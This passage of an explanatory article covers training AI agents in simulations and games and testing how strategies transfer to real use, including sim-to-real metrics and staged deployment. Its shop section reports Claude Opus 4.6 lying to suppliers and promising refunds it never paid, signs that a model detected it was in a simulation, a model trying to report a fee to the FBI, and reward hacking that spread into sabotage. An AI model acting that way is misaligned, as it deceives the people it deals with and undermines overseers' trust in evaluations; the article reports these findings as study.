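Format does not fully explain the gains in reasoning, because the models that trained against Gemini had to write moves in the same format and improved less. Chen and colleagues also separated format from content, but in the model's input rather than its output. Three of their four small models did better at Sokoban when the program gave the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets along with a drawing of the board. One of the three roughly doubled its success rate, from 25.6% to 52.7%, but the fourth model fell from 31.4% to 26.2%. Training failed when the researchers kept the wording but replaced the coordinates with random ones.

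Weak baselines are a more serious problem for comparisons between papers. On AMC 2023, another school competition, Liu and colleagues measured Qwen3-4B-Base at 42.4%, and self-play raised its score to 61.6% in the original SPIRAL experiments. Feng and colleagues measured the same base model at 50%, but when they reran SPIRAL with its published code and their own configuration, the trained model scored 45%. The two results for the trained model differ by 16.6 points, more than SPIRAL's average gain of 10.5. AMC 2023 is a short test and the set-ups differ, so the rerun doesn't refute SPIRAL, but other groups need to replicate gains of this size.

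Success may depend on what a model learned in pretraining. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict exactly how text environments would respond to an action. Without any training for the task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 65% of the time in ALFWorld and 18% in TextWorld, a set of generated text adventures. Three examples raised these figures to 77% and 49%. A model that improves quickly in a simulated kitchen may therefore be using a lot of existing knowledge about kitchens, or about ALFWorld itself.

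Chen and colleagues measured familiarity by perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would make a model as uncertain as it is about the next piece of text. Sokoban's boards had a perplexity of 163.9 for a small model, although each square has only seven possible contents. Descriptions in ALFWorld and Webshop had perplexities of about 12 or less.

In the familiar environments, training improved both the success rate of a single attempt and the chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. In Sokoban, the single-attempt rate rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but the eight-attempt rate fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. This can happen when a model becomes more reliable on some levels and loses the ability to solve others. Suppose a model solves five of ten levels 30% of the time each and never solves the other five. It succeeds in 15% of single attempts and solves about 47% of the levels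 within eight attempts. If training makes it solve three levels 85% of the time and the others never, the single-attempt rate rises to 25.5% and the eight-attempt rate falls to 30%.

This pattern suggests that reinforcement learning often strengthens solutions a model could already find, but the pattern doesn't always hold. In another of Chen and colleagues' Sokoban experiments, the success rate within 1,024 attempts rose for the first 400 training steps before success rates over many attempts began to fall, so the model may have learned some new solutions by acting. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined the internals of small models trained on noughts and crosses. Their play improved greatly, but the paper attributes this to better use of cues already in the prompt, not to reasoning beyond them.

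All of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, and Chen and colleagues ran each of theirs only once. The most informative test of SPIRAL's gains in mathematics would give the model hundreds of attempts at each problem before and after training on the games. If the model eventually solved the same problems without that training, the games would have made its existing skills more reliable without adding new ones.

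### Practice in invented worlds

Prior knowledge can also interfere with training. A model that is supposed to learn to use a search engine may answer from memory, and then searching brings it no extra reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the developers of the Qwen models, describes a way to avoid this. One language model simulates a search engine for a fictional world with its own companies, products and statistics. A second model has to search for the answers because it can't have read them in pretraining.

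After training in 1,000 such worlds, the agent's score on a test that required searching the real web rose from 34.0% to 50.3%. The score combines the accuracy and completeness of the facts an agent collects. An agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6% over the same number of steps. The simulator was designed to leave full answers out of its search results, so the agent trained in it learned to open about 4 pages per task, up from 2.5. Short extracts in the live engine's results often contained the answer, and the agent trained with it learned to open fewer pages.

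The benefit depended on how the developers controlled the simulator. On a test of software tool use, an agent scored 32.4% before training, 31.5% after training in an ordinary simulation and 36.1% after training in one with detailed instructions about hidden states and deliberate faults. Li and colleagues also found that results depended on the environment. They had agents act inside a learned simulator, then replayed the actions in the actual text environment. The replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as direct play in ALFWorld, but only 67% as often in Webshop, where search results are much harder to predict.

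### Agents that play many video games

Commercial video games are closer to physical settings, because the agent has to interpret moving images and control a body. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent built on the Gemini language model. The agent watches the screen, follows instructions in words or pictures, and plays with a virtual keyboard and mouse, so it can use the same controls in every game. It did much better than its predecessor across a range of three-dimensional games, including games it had not trained on. DeepMind also tried it in worlds generated by Genie 3.

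SIMA 2 can keep learning in a new game without human demonstrations. Gemini proposes tasks and scores the agent's attempts, and the agent trains on the results. A designer doesn't have to write a reward, but any mistake in Gemini's scoring becomes part of the reward. DeepMind acknowledges that the agent still has trouble with long tasks, has a short memory and lacks precise control. DeepMind tested it in virtual worlds, so the results don't measure how well its skills transfer to robots.

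NVIDIA's *NitroGen* (2025) trained a model to play games by imitating 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. When the researchers trained it further on an unfamiliar game, it succeeded up to 52% more often than a model that started from scratch. This is evidence that training on many games makes a new one easier to learn, but it doesn't show that the model can play a new game without further training.

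### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

A language model may play a famous game well because its training data included strategy guides for it. The ARC Prize Foundation (March 2026) designed *ARC-AGI-3* to avoid this problem. Its games are small, unfamiliar grid worlds without instructions, so the agent has to act to find out what its controls do and what counts as winning. The score also depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. People can solve all of the games, while the best score for a leading model at the benchmark's release was 0.50%, according to an April revision of the foundation's paper.

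Scores have risen quickly since then. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports a score of 30.16% for that model. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because each used a different harness, the software that presents the game to the model and records what has happened. The 62.7% came from a standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing models. The 99.9% came from a harness with features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's memory.

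Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that the format in which a model sees the game also affects its score in Craftax, a survival game that combines exploring, gathering and fighting across nine floors. GPT-5.6 Sol earned an average of 0.3% of the maximum reward from the game's original text descriptions, 3.7% from images and 11.4% from a grid of symbols, with only five games per format. A low score can therefore mean that the model couldn't make sense of the display, so it is weak evidence about whether the model could plan.

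A model may score high on ARC-AGI-3 because it has become better at learning in general, or because its developer trained it on many similar games and it learned the conventions of the genre. Readers can't tell which from the score alone. The games also have features that most workplaces lack: a hidden but definite goal, a clear signal when the player reaches it, and mistakes that waste only a few moves. The foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence. In a single trial of Craftax with a more elaborate harness, the same model earned 51.4% of the maximum reward, so near-perfect play in small unfamiliar games does not guarantee near-perfect play in a longer one.

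### A simulated shop and real ones

Running a shop is one of the few tasks where a simulation can be compared with the real job. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of the company Andon Labs had language models run a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, pays a daily fee, finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model failed badly in some runs, including one in which Claude treated the continuing daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

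Anthropic and Andon Labs then had a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (June 2025) reports that the shop lost money. Claude found suppliers and took special orders competently, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, whereas the simulated customers in Vending-Bench bought according to a formula and could not argue.

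*Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) reports a better result with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The shop largely stopped losing money and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had also given the model better records and required it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and credits such procedures with much of the improvement. Staff could still mislead the model. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until someone pointed out that American law forbids this. The same month, journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded a similar machine in their newsroom to give away its stock, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt.

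Andon Labs used its experience with real vending machines to design Vending-Bench 2, which adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished a simulated year with a record balance of about $8,000. Told to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, the model promised customers refunds that it never paid and lied to suppliers about competing offers. Andon Labs saw signs that the model had detected that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently with real customers. Reward hacking, or earning reward by cheating at the task, can also carry over from training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model that had learned to cheat in programming environments also attempted sabotage in other settings.

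Simulated profit can fail to reflect what matters most in a real shop. In the office shop, the main difficulty was people who bargained, joked and lied, and the simulated profit of 2025 gave almost no information about how a model would treat them. The comparison between the simulated and real shops was not controlled, because the models, tools and customers all differed.

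## Testing whether a strategy will transfer

A good balance in the simulated shop was weak evidence about how a real shop would do. Alderson and Doyle (2010) describe the general problem in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*. Simulation and prototyping tools have become so good that engineers can easily "demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". David Woods, who studies how complex systems fail, calls this Doyle's catch, after the control engineer John Doyle. Woods adds that real conditions are usually far from ideal, and that only a robust system can move from demonstration to real use.

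Alderson and Doyle argue that getting a system to work under ideal conditions usually takes only a small fraction of the complexity needed to keep it working when its surroundings and components vary. A successful demonstration can therefore come early in a project, when most of the effort may still lie ahead.

A successful demonstration is strong evidence that a policy is good only if a bad policy would probably have failed. Suppose a policy is equally likely to be good or bad, and a good one passes 95% of the time. If a bad one would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the policy is good from 50% to only 51%. If a bad one would pass 20% of the time, a pass raises it to 83%. Doyle's catch is therefore a reason to design tests that a bad policy would probably fail. Demonstrated abilities can still transfer, as they did when the Swift drone and the walking robot ANYmal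 worked outside their simulators.

### Listing what may vary

Alderson and Doyle call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a given set of disturbances. A testable claim of robustness therefore has to specify the system, the property, the disturbances and how much change is acceptable. For example, "the robot is robust" becomes testable when restated as "the robot delivers at least 90% of its boxes on any floor with a friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.9."

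Engineers begin by listing the conditions that may differ between training and real use. For a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse, these might include aisle layout, floor friction, load weight and lighting. The engineers then decide which values and combinations of values to keep out of training.

Kirk and colleagues point out that benchmarks relying entirely on procedural generation make it difficult to find out which changes cause a policy to fail. In Procgen, a seed determines everything about a level. Researchers can hold out seeds for testing, but they can't use the seed to hold out a specific feature, such as wide pits or fast enemies, and levels with consecutive seeds are no more alike than any others. If a policy fails on a fifth of new seeds, researchers can't tell why from the score. In the Distracting Control Suite, a set of simulated control tasks, researchers can directly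 set factors such as the colours of objects and the camera angle. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, so that a program generates varied levels and researchers control the factors they want to study.

Suppose the warehouse robot trained on floors with friction from 0.5 to 0.65 and from 0.75 to 0.9, and with loads of up to 20 kilograms. It carried loads above 15 kilograms only on the less slippery floors. The engineers could then run five tests and get results such as these.

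| Held-out condition | What it tests | Success |
|---|---|---|
| New aisle layouts | Whether the robot memorised layouts | 94% |
| Friction from 0.65 to 0.75 | Interpolation, within the training range | 92% |
| Friction from 0.3 to 0.5 | Extrapolation, beyond the training range | 55% |
| Loads of 20 to 25 kilograms | Extrapolation in another factor | 88% |
| Loads above 15 kilograms, friction from 0.5 to 0.65 | A new combination of familiar values | 46% |

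The average is 75%, which describes none of these conditions well and would change if the engineers added another test of layouts. The separate scores are more useful because they show that a warehouse with dry floors could probably use this robot, and that the engineers need to work on slippery floors, especially with heavy loads.

Different changes can require different kinds of generalisation. In Kirk and colleagues' block-stacking example, an agent might face familiar blocks in a new arrangement, a taller stack than any in training, or blocks of a new colour. An agent that handles new colours could still fail with taller stacks.

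The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Five factors with four values each give 1,024 combinations, but a carefully chosen set of 16 includes every pair of values from different factors. Those 16 tests can expose a problem with heavy loads on slippery floors, but they may miss one that appears only when the light is also poor.

### Finding where performance collapses

One test outside the training range is not enough to show how a policy fails. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) defines brittleness as a rapid collapse in performance when events push a system beyond what it can handle. He argues that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible for them realise.

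Engineers should increase the difficulty of a test in steps until performance drops, because a test at one level can miss a sharp drop just beyond it. Suppose two policies both succeed 90% of the time at a friction of 0.5. As the floor gets more slippery, the first falls to 85%, 78% and 70% at frictions of 0.45, 0.4 and 0.35, while the second falls to 88%, 86% and 10%. A single test at 0.4 would favour the second policy, which fails 90% of the time at 0.35.

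The test conditions also need to be realistic. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026), which concerns software agents that work through a computer's command line, includes a grading scheme that scores a condition's realism separately from the quality of its implementation. A condition gets the highest mark for realism only if it closely matches a known kind of failure in deployed systems. An implementation gets the lowest mark if it contradicts the condition, depends mainly on machinery that exists only in the test, or changes the task in some unrelated way. For example, a robot might fail a "slippery floor" test because the simulator handles low friction badly, and that failure would reveal little about how the robot would perform on wet concrete.

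Held-out conditions become less informative as engineers use the results to change the training. If the engineers keep changing it until the 46% rises, they have fitted the robot to that test. They need another set of conditions that they use only for the final decision.

### Easier tasks, adversaries and unfamiliar partners

Making a task easier can expose a shortcut that an agent has learned, as HackAtari did with a motionless Pong opponent. Testers should also train an agent on the easier version for comparison.

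An adversary can find failures that random tests would almost always miss. If a Go program misjudges a kind of position that arises in one ordinary game in a million, a test of 3,000 ordinary games has only a 0.3% chance of including one. The adversary that beat KataGo steered nearly every game into such a position, so its win rate doesn't show how often KataGo fails in ordinary play. If some users may be hostile, engineers need to know both the adversary's win rate and the failure rate in ordinary play.

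Testing a strategy with unfamiliar partners shows whether it depends on private conventions. Self-play driving policies showed this dependence when they drove among cars that were not copies of themselves. Varying the friction of the road will not reveal that a policy relies on other cars yielding. Kirk and colleagues leave the problem of unfamiliar partners out of their survey, noting that researchers usually tackle it with different methods. A tester has to collect partners who behave differently from one another, including people, and report the score with each group.

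### Judging a simulator as a test instrument

Most of these tests are practical only in simulation, so engineers need to know whether simulated scores predict real ones. They run several policies of different quality in both the simulator and the real world, with matching starting conditions, and compare the results. They test several because the gap between simulated and real scores might be quite different from one policy to the next.

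Researchers commonly report several measures of agreement. Let $S_i$ and $R_i$ be the success rates of policy $i$ in simulation and in reality, with means $\bar S$ and $\bar R$ over $n$ policies. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}.$$

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. It treats all mistakes of rank alike, as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out, whether the two policies differ by 1 point in reality or by 40. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes the size of the difference into account. For each policy, it finds the others that the simulator puts in the wrong order relative to it, takes the largest real difference among them, and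 averages the results:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j \; |R_i-R_j|\,\mathbf{1}\left[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the simulator gets the order wrong and 0 otherwise, so a simulator that ranks every policy correctly has an MMRV of 0. None of these three measures detects a simulator that scores every policy too high by the same amount. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies for a surgical robot, therefore adds the mean bias error, the average of $S_i - R_i$.

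The table compares two invented simulators on four policies.

| | Reality | Generous simulator | Unbiased simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 30% | 60% | 32% |
| Policy B | 40% | 65% | 38% |
| Policy C | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| Policy D | 70% | 95% | 59% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Spearman correlation | | 1 | 0.8 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.05 |
| Mean bias error | | +25 points | 0 |

The generous simulator overstates every score but ranks the policies correctly, so it is better for choosing among them. Relying on it to decide whether policy D is ready for use would be dangerous, because policy D fails 5% of the time in that simulator but 30% of the time in reality. The other simulator has no bias on average, but it would lead engineers to wrongly choose policy C over policy D.

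Calculating one correlation across several tasks can hide a simulator's errors in ranking policies. Suppose policies A and B succeed 85% and 95% of the time on an easy task in the real world, and 5% and 15% of the time on a hard one. If a simulator swaps the two policies' scores on both tasks, it ranks the worse policy first each time, but the correlation over all four pairs of scores is still 0.97 because both policies still score much higher on the easy task. *H2RBench* (2026) calculates its correlations over 16 combinations of method and task, and adds MMRV to check the order of the methods within each task.

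### Agreement measured on real robots

*RoboWorld* (2026) reports that results in a simulator built from a learned world model agreed very closely with results on real robots. It took starting conditions from RoboArena, which ranks policies by their performance on physical robots, and ran the same eight policies in the simulator, using GPT-4o to score the results. The Pearson correlation with the real leaderboard was 0.989 and the Spearman correlation was 0.970. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight gives a Spearman correlation of 0.976. The simulated evaluation took 100 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

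Other researchers have found similar agreement. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real scores for four policies on three tasks, and the scores themselves were nearly equal. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video-generating model correctly ranked eight versions of a robot policy. The researchers also tested these versions on real robots in 80 combinations of scene and instruction.

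Real-world scores are uncertain when they come from few trials. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared simulated and real performance on four tasks, from 20 starting positions each. If a policy succeeds in 14 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 46% to 88%. With 20 trials each, a policy with a true success rate of 60% will outscore one with a rate of 70% about one time in five. An apparent ranking error may therefore come from chance in the real trials rather than from the simulator. In *RoboWorld*, the correlation between simulated and real scores rose as the number of trials increased.

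The choice of policies used to check a simulator also matters. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulator with reality using three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. A simulator might produce this result even if it could only separate very good policies from very bad ones. However, the bad policy also failed in the same way in both settings, by repeatedly trying and failing to grasp the carrot. Matching failures like this are evidence that a simulator reproduces the cause of a policy's failure as well as its score.

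A simulator may also predict real performance well for existing policies but badly for a new one. Reinforcement learning favours policies that exploit a simulator's errors, so the gap between simulated and real performance can be much larger for a policy trained in the simulator than for policies trained elsewhere. Engineers who train and test policies in the same simulator need to include policies trained in it when they measure how well it matches reality.

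### How many trials rule out a rare failure

Even a perfect test has to be long enough to catch rare failures. If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is the value that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

After 20 successes in 20 trials, $p_{\max}$ is 13.9%. A robot that drops one box in eight would have about a 7% chance of succeeding in all 20. For larger $n$, $p_{\max}$ is close to $3/n$.

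| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

At five minutes per delivery, 2,995 trials take about 250 hours. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials. Even a robot twice as reliable as required, failing once in 2,000 deliveries, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 without a failure.

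A pass is weaker evidence when engineers have tested several versions of a policy. If they test five versions that each have a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes. Engineers also can't simply add an earlier version's trials to a later one's, since the change that fixed one failure may have introduced another.

Engineers can learn more from each trial by recording how close the policy came to failing. Woods recommends measuring how much of a system's capacity to respond is already in use. In the earlier braking example, a car that starts to brake 100 metres before the line uses 23% of the friction available in the simulator, and one that starts at 22.7 metres uses all of it. Both stop at the line and count as successes, but recording friction use shows in a single trial that the second car has no friction to spare.

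### When the trials do not resemble later use

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble later use. The second assumption is more likely to fail. Suppose the robot completes 3,000 deliveries on dry floors without a failure, then moves to a warehouse where 5% of deliveries cross a wet floor, and it fails on 20% of those. Its failure rate there is at least 1%, ten times the limit the trials seemed to establish, and more trials on dry floors would not have revealed the problem.

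Trials aren't independent when they share a hidden cause of failure. Suppose the robot always fails in 10% of warehouses because of how their floors reflect light. If engineers run 300 trials in each of ten warehouses, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten has such a floor and the robot passes all 3,000 trials. For this kind of failure, the engineers have run only ten independent trials. Alderson and Doyle cite the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, where software left over from Ariane 4 crashed the backup flight computer and, moments later, the main one. If two computers each fail once in 1,000 flights, they would fail together once in a million flights if their failures were independent, but a shared fault makes both fail whenever it appears.

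Reliability figures usually cover failures that somebody anticipated. Gorman and Payne (2019), in *Using Resilience to Inform Autonomous System Reliability Assessment*, argue that such figures are not enough for autonomous ships, whose operating conditions can vary enormously. Alderson (2019), in *Outmaneuvering Complexity in Worlds of Surprise*, distinguishes situational surprises, which fit existing beliefs about how things work, from fundamental ones, which refute them. A warehouse robot's engineers know that floors get wet and can estimate how often, so they can add wet floors to the test, but they can't estimate the frequency of something they haven't thought of.

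Testing can give complete certainty only when everything that matters is bounded. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. If the only requirement is the correct sum under fixed rules of logic, an engineer can check all 65,536 possible pairs of inputs. In an open and changing world, some conditions appear only after deployment, so testing can reduce uncertainty but can't certify that none is left.

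### Deploying in stages

Engineers can limit the harm from these remaining uncertainties by expanding a policy's use in stages, each more realistic than the last but giving them less control. *A Deployment-First Methodology to Mechanism Design and Refinement in Distributed Systems* (2023) describes the same trade-off for software that runs on many computers at once. Simulations are easy to change. It is almost impossible to return a live system to the same conditions, but some failures can be detected only in live systems. For the warehouse robot, the stages might look like this:

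| Stage | What it adds | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Many repeatable trials, including dangerous ones | A low score on any important factor, or success that depends on impossible physics |
| Real robot in a closed test area | Real motors, sensors and floors | A score well below the simulated one, or a kind of failure the simulator never produced |
| Supervised use in one warehouse | Real tasks and people | Any serious injury or near miss, or too many interventions |
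| Wider use | New sites and rare events | More incidents than the agreed limit, or conditions outside the tested range |

The engineers should set the limits before they see the results, because they may be tempted to explain away a failure when a launch is close. Swift's engineers used a version of the second stage when they first flew the drone with external cameras tracking its position. The self-play driving policy for Tartu would have failed the first stage, because it drove through stop signs in simulation, sometimes dangerously.

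During supervised use, engineers need to record each intervention as well as each accident, and judge what would have happened if the supervisor hadn't intervened. If a robot fails once in 1,000 deliveries and the supervisor catches 95% of those failures in time, it will have an accident only once in 20,000 deliveries. Counting only accidents would make the robot look 20 times as reliable as it is without the supervisor.

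The supervisor may also do worse than expected. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a study of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. In some, one automated system compensated for another's misbehaviour until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was even harder for the crew to recover from. Control sometimes passed to the crew late and abruptly. Woods recommends testing how well people and machines coordinate when something disrupts their work. For the warehouse robot, this means creating faults during supervised trials and checking whether the supervisor notices and can take over in time.

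Failures too rare to appear in testing can become frequent in wider use. After 3,000 trials without failure, a failure rate of just under 1 in 1,000 is still possible, and at that rate a fleet that makes 100,000 deliveries a day could have nearly 100 failures a day. Adding sites a few at a time lets engineers detect such a rate while the number of failures is still small. It also gives them evidence from more warehouses, which they need more than evidence from further deliveries in the same one.
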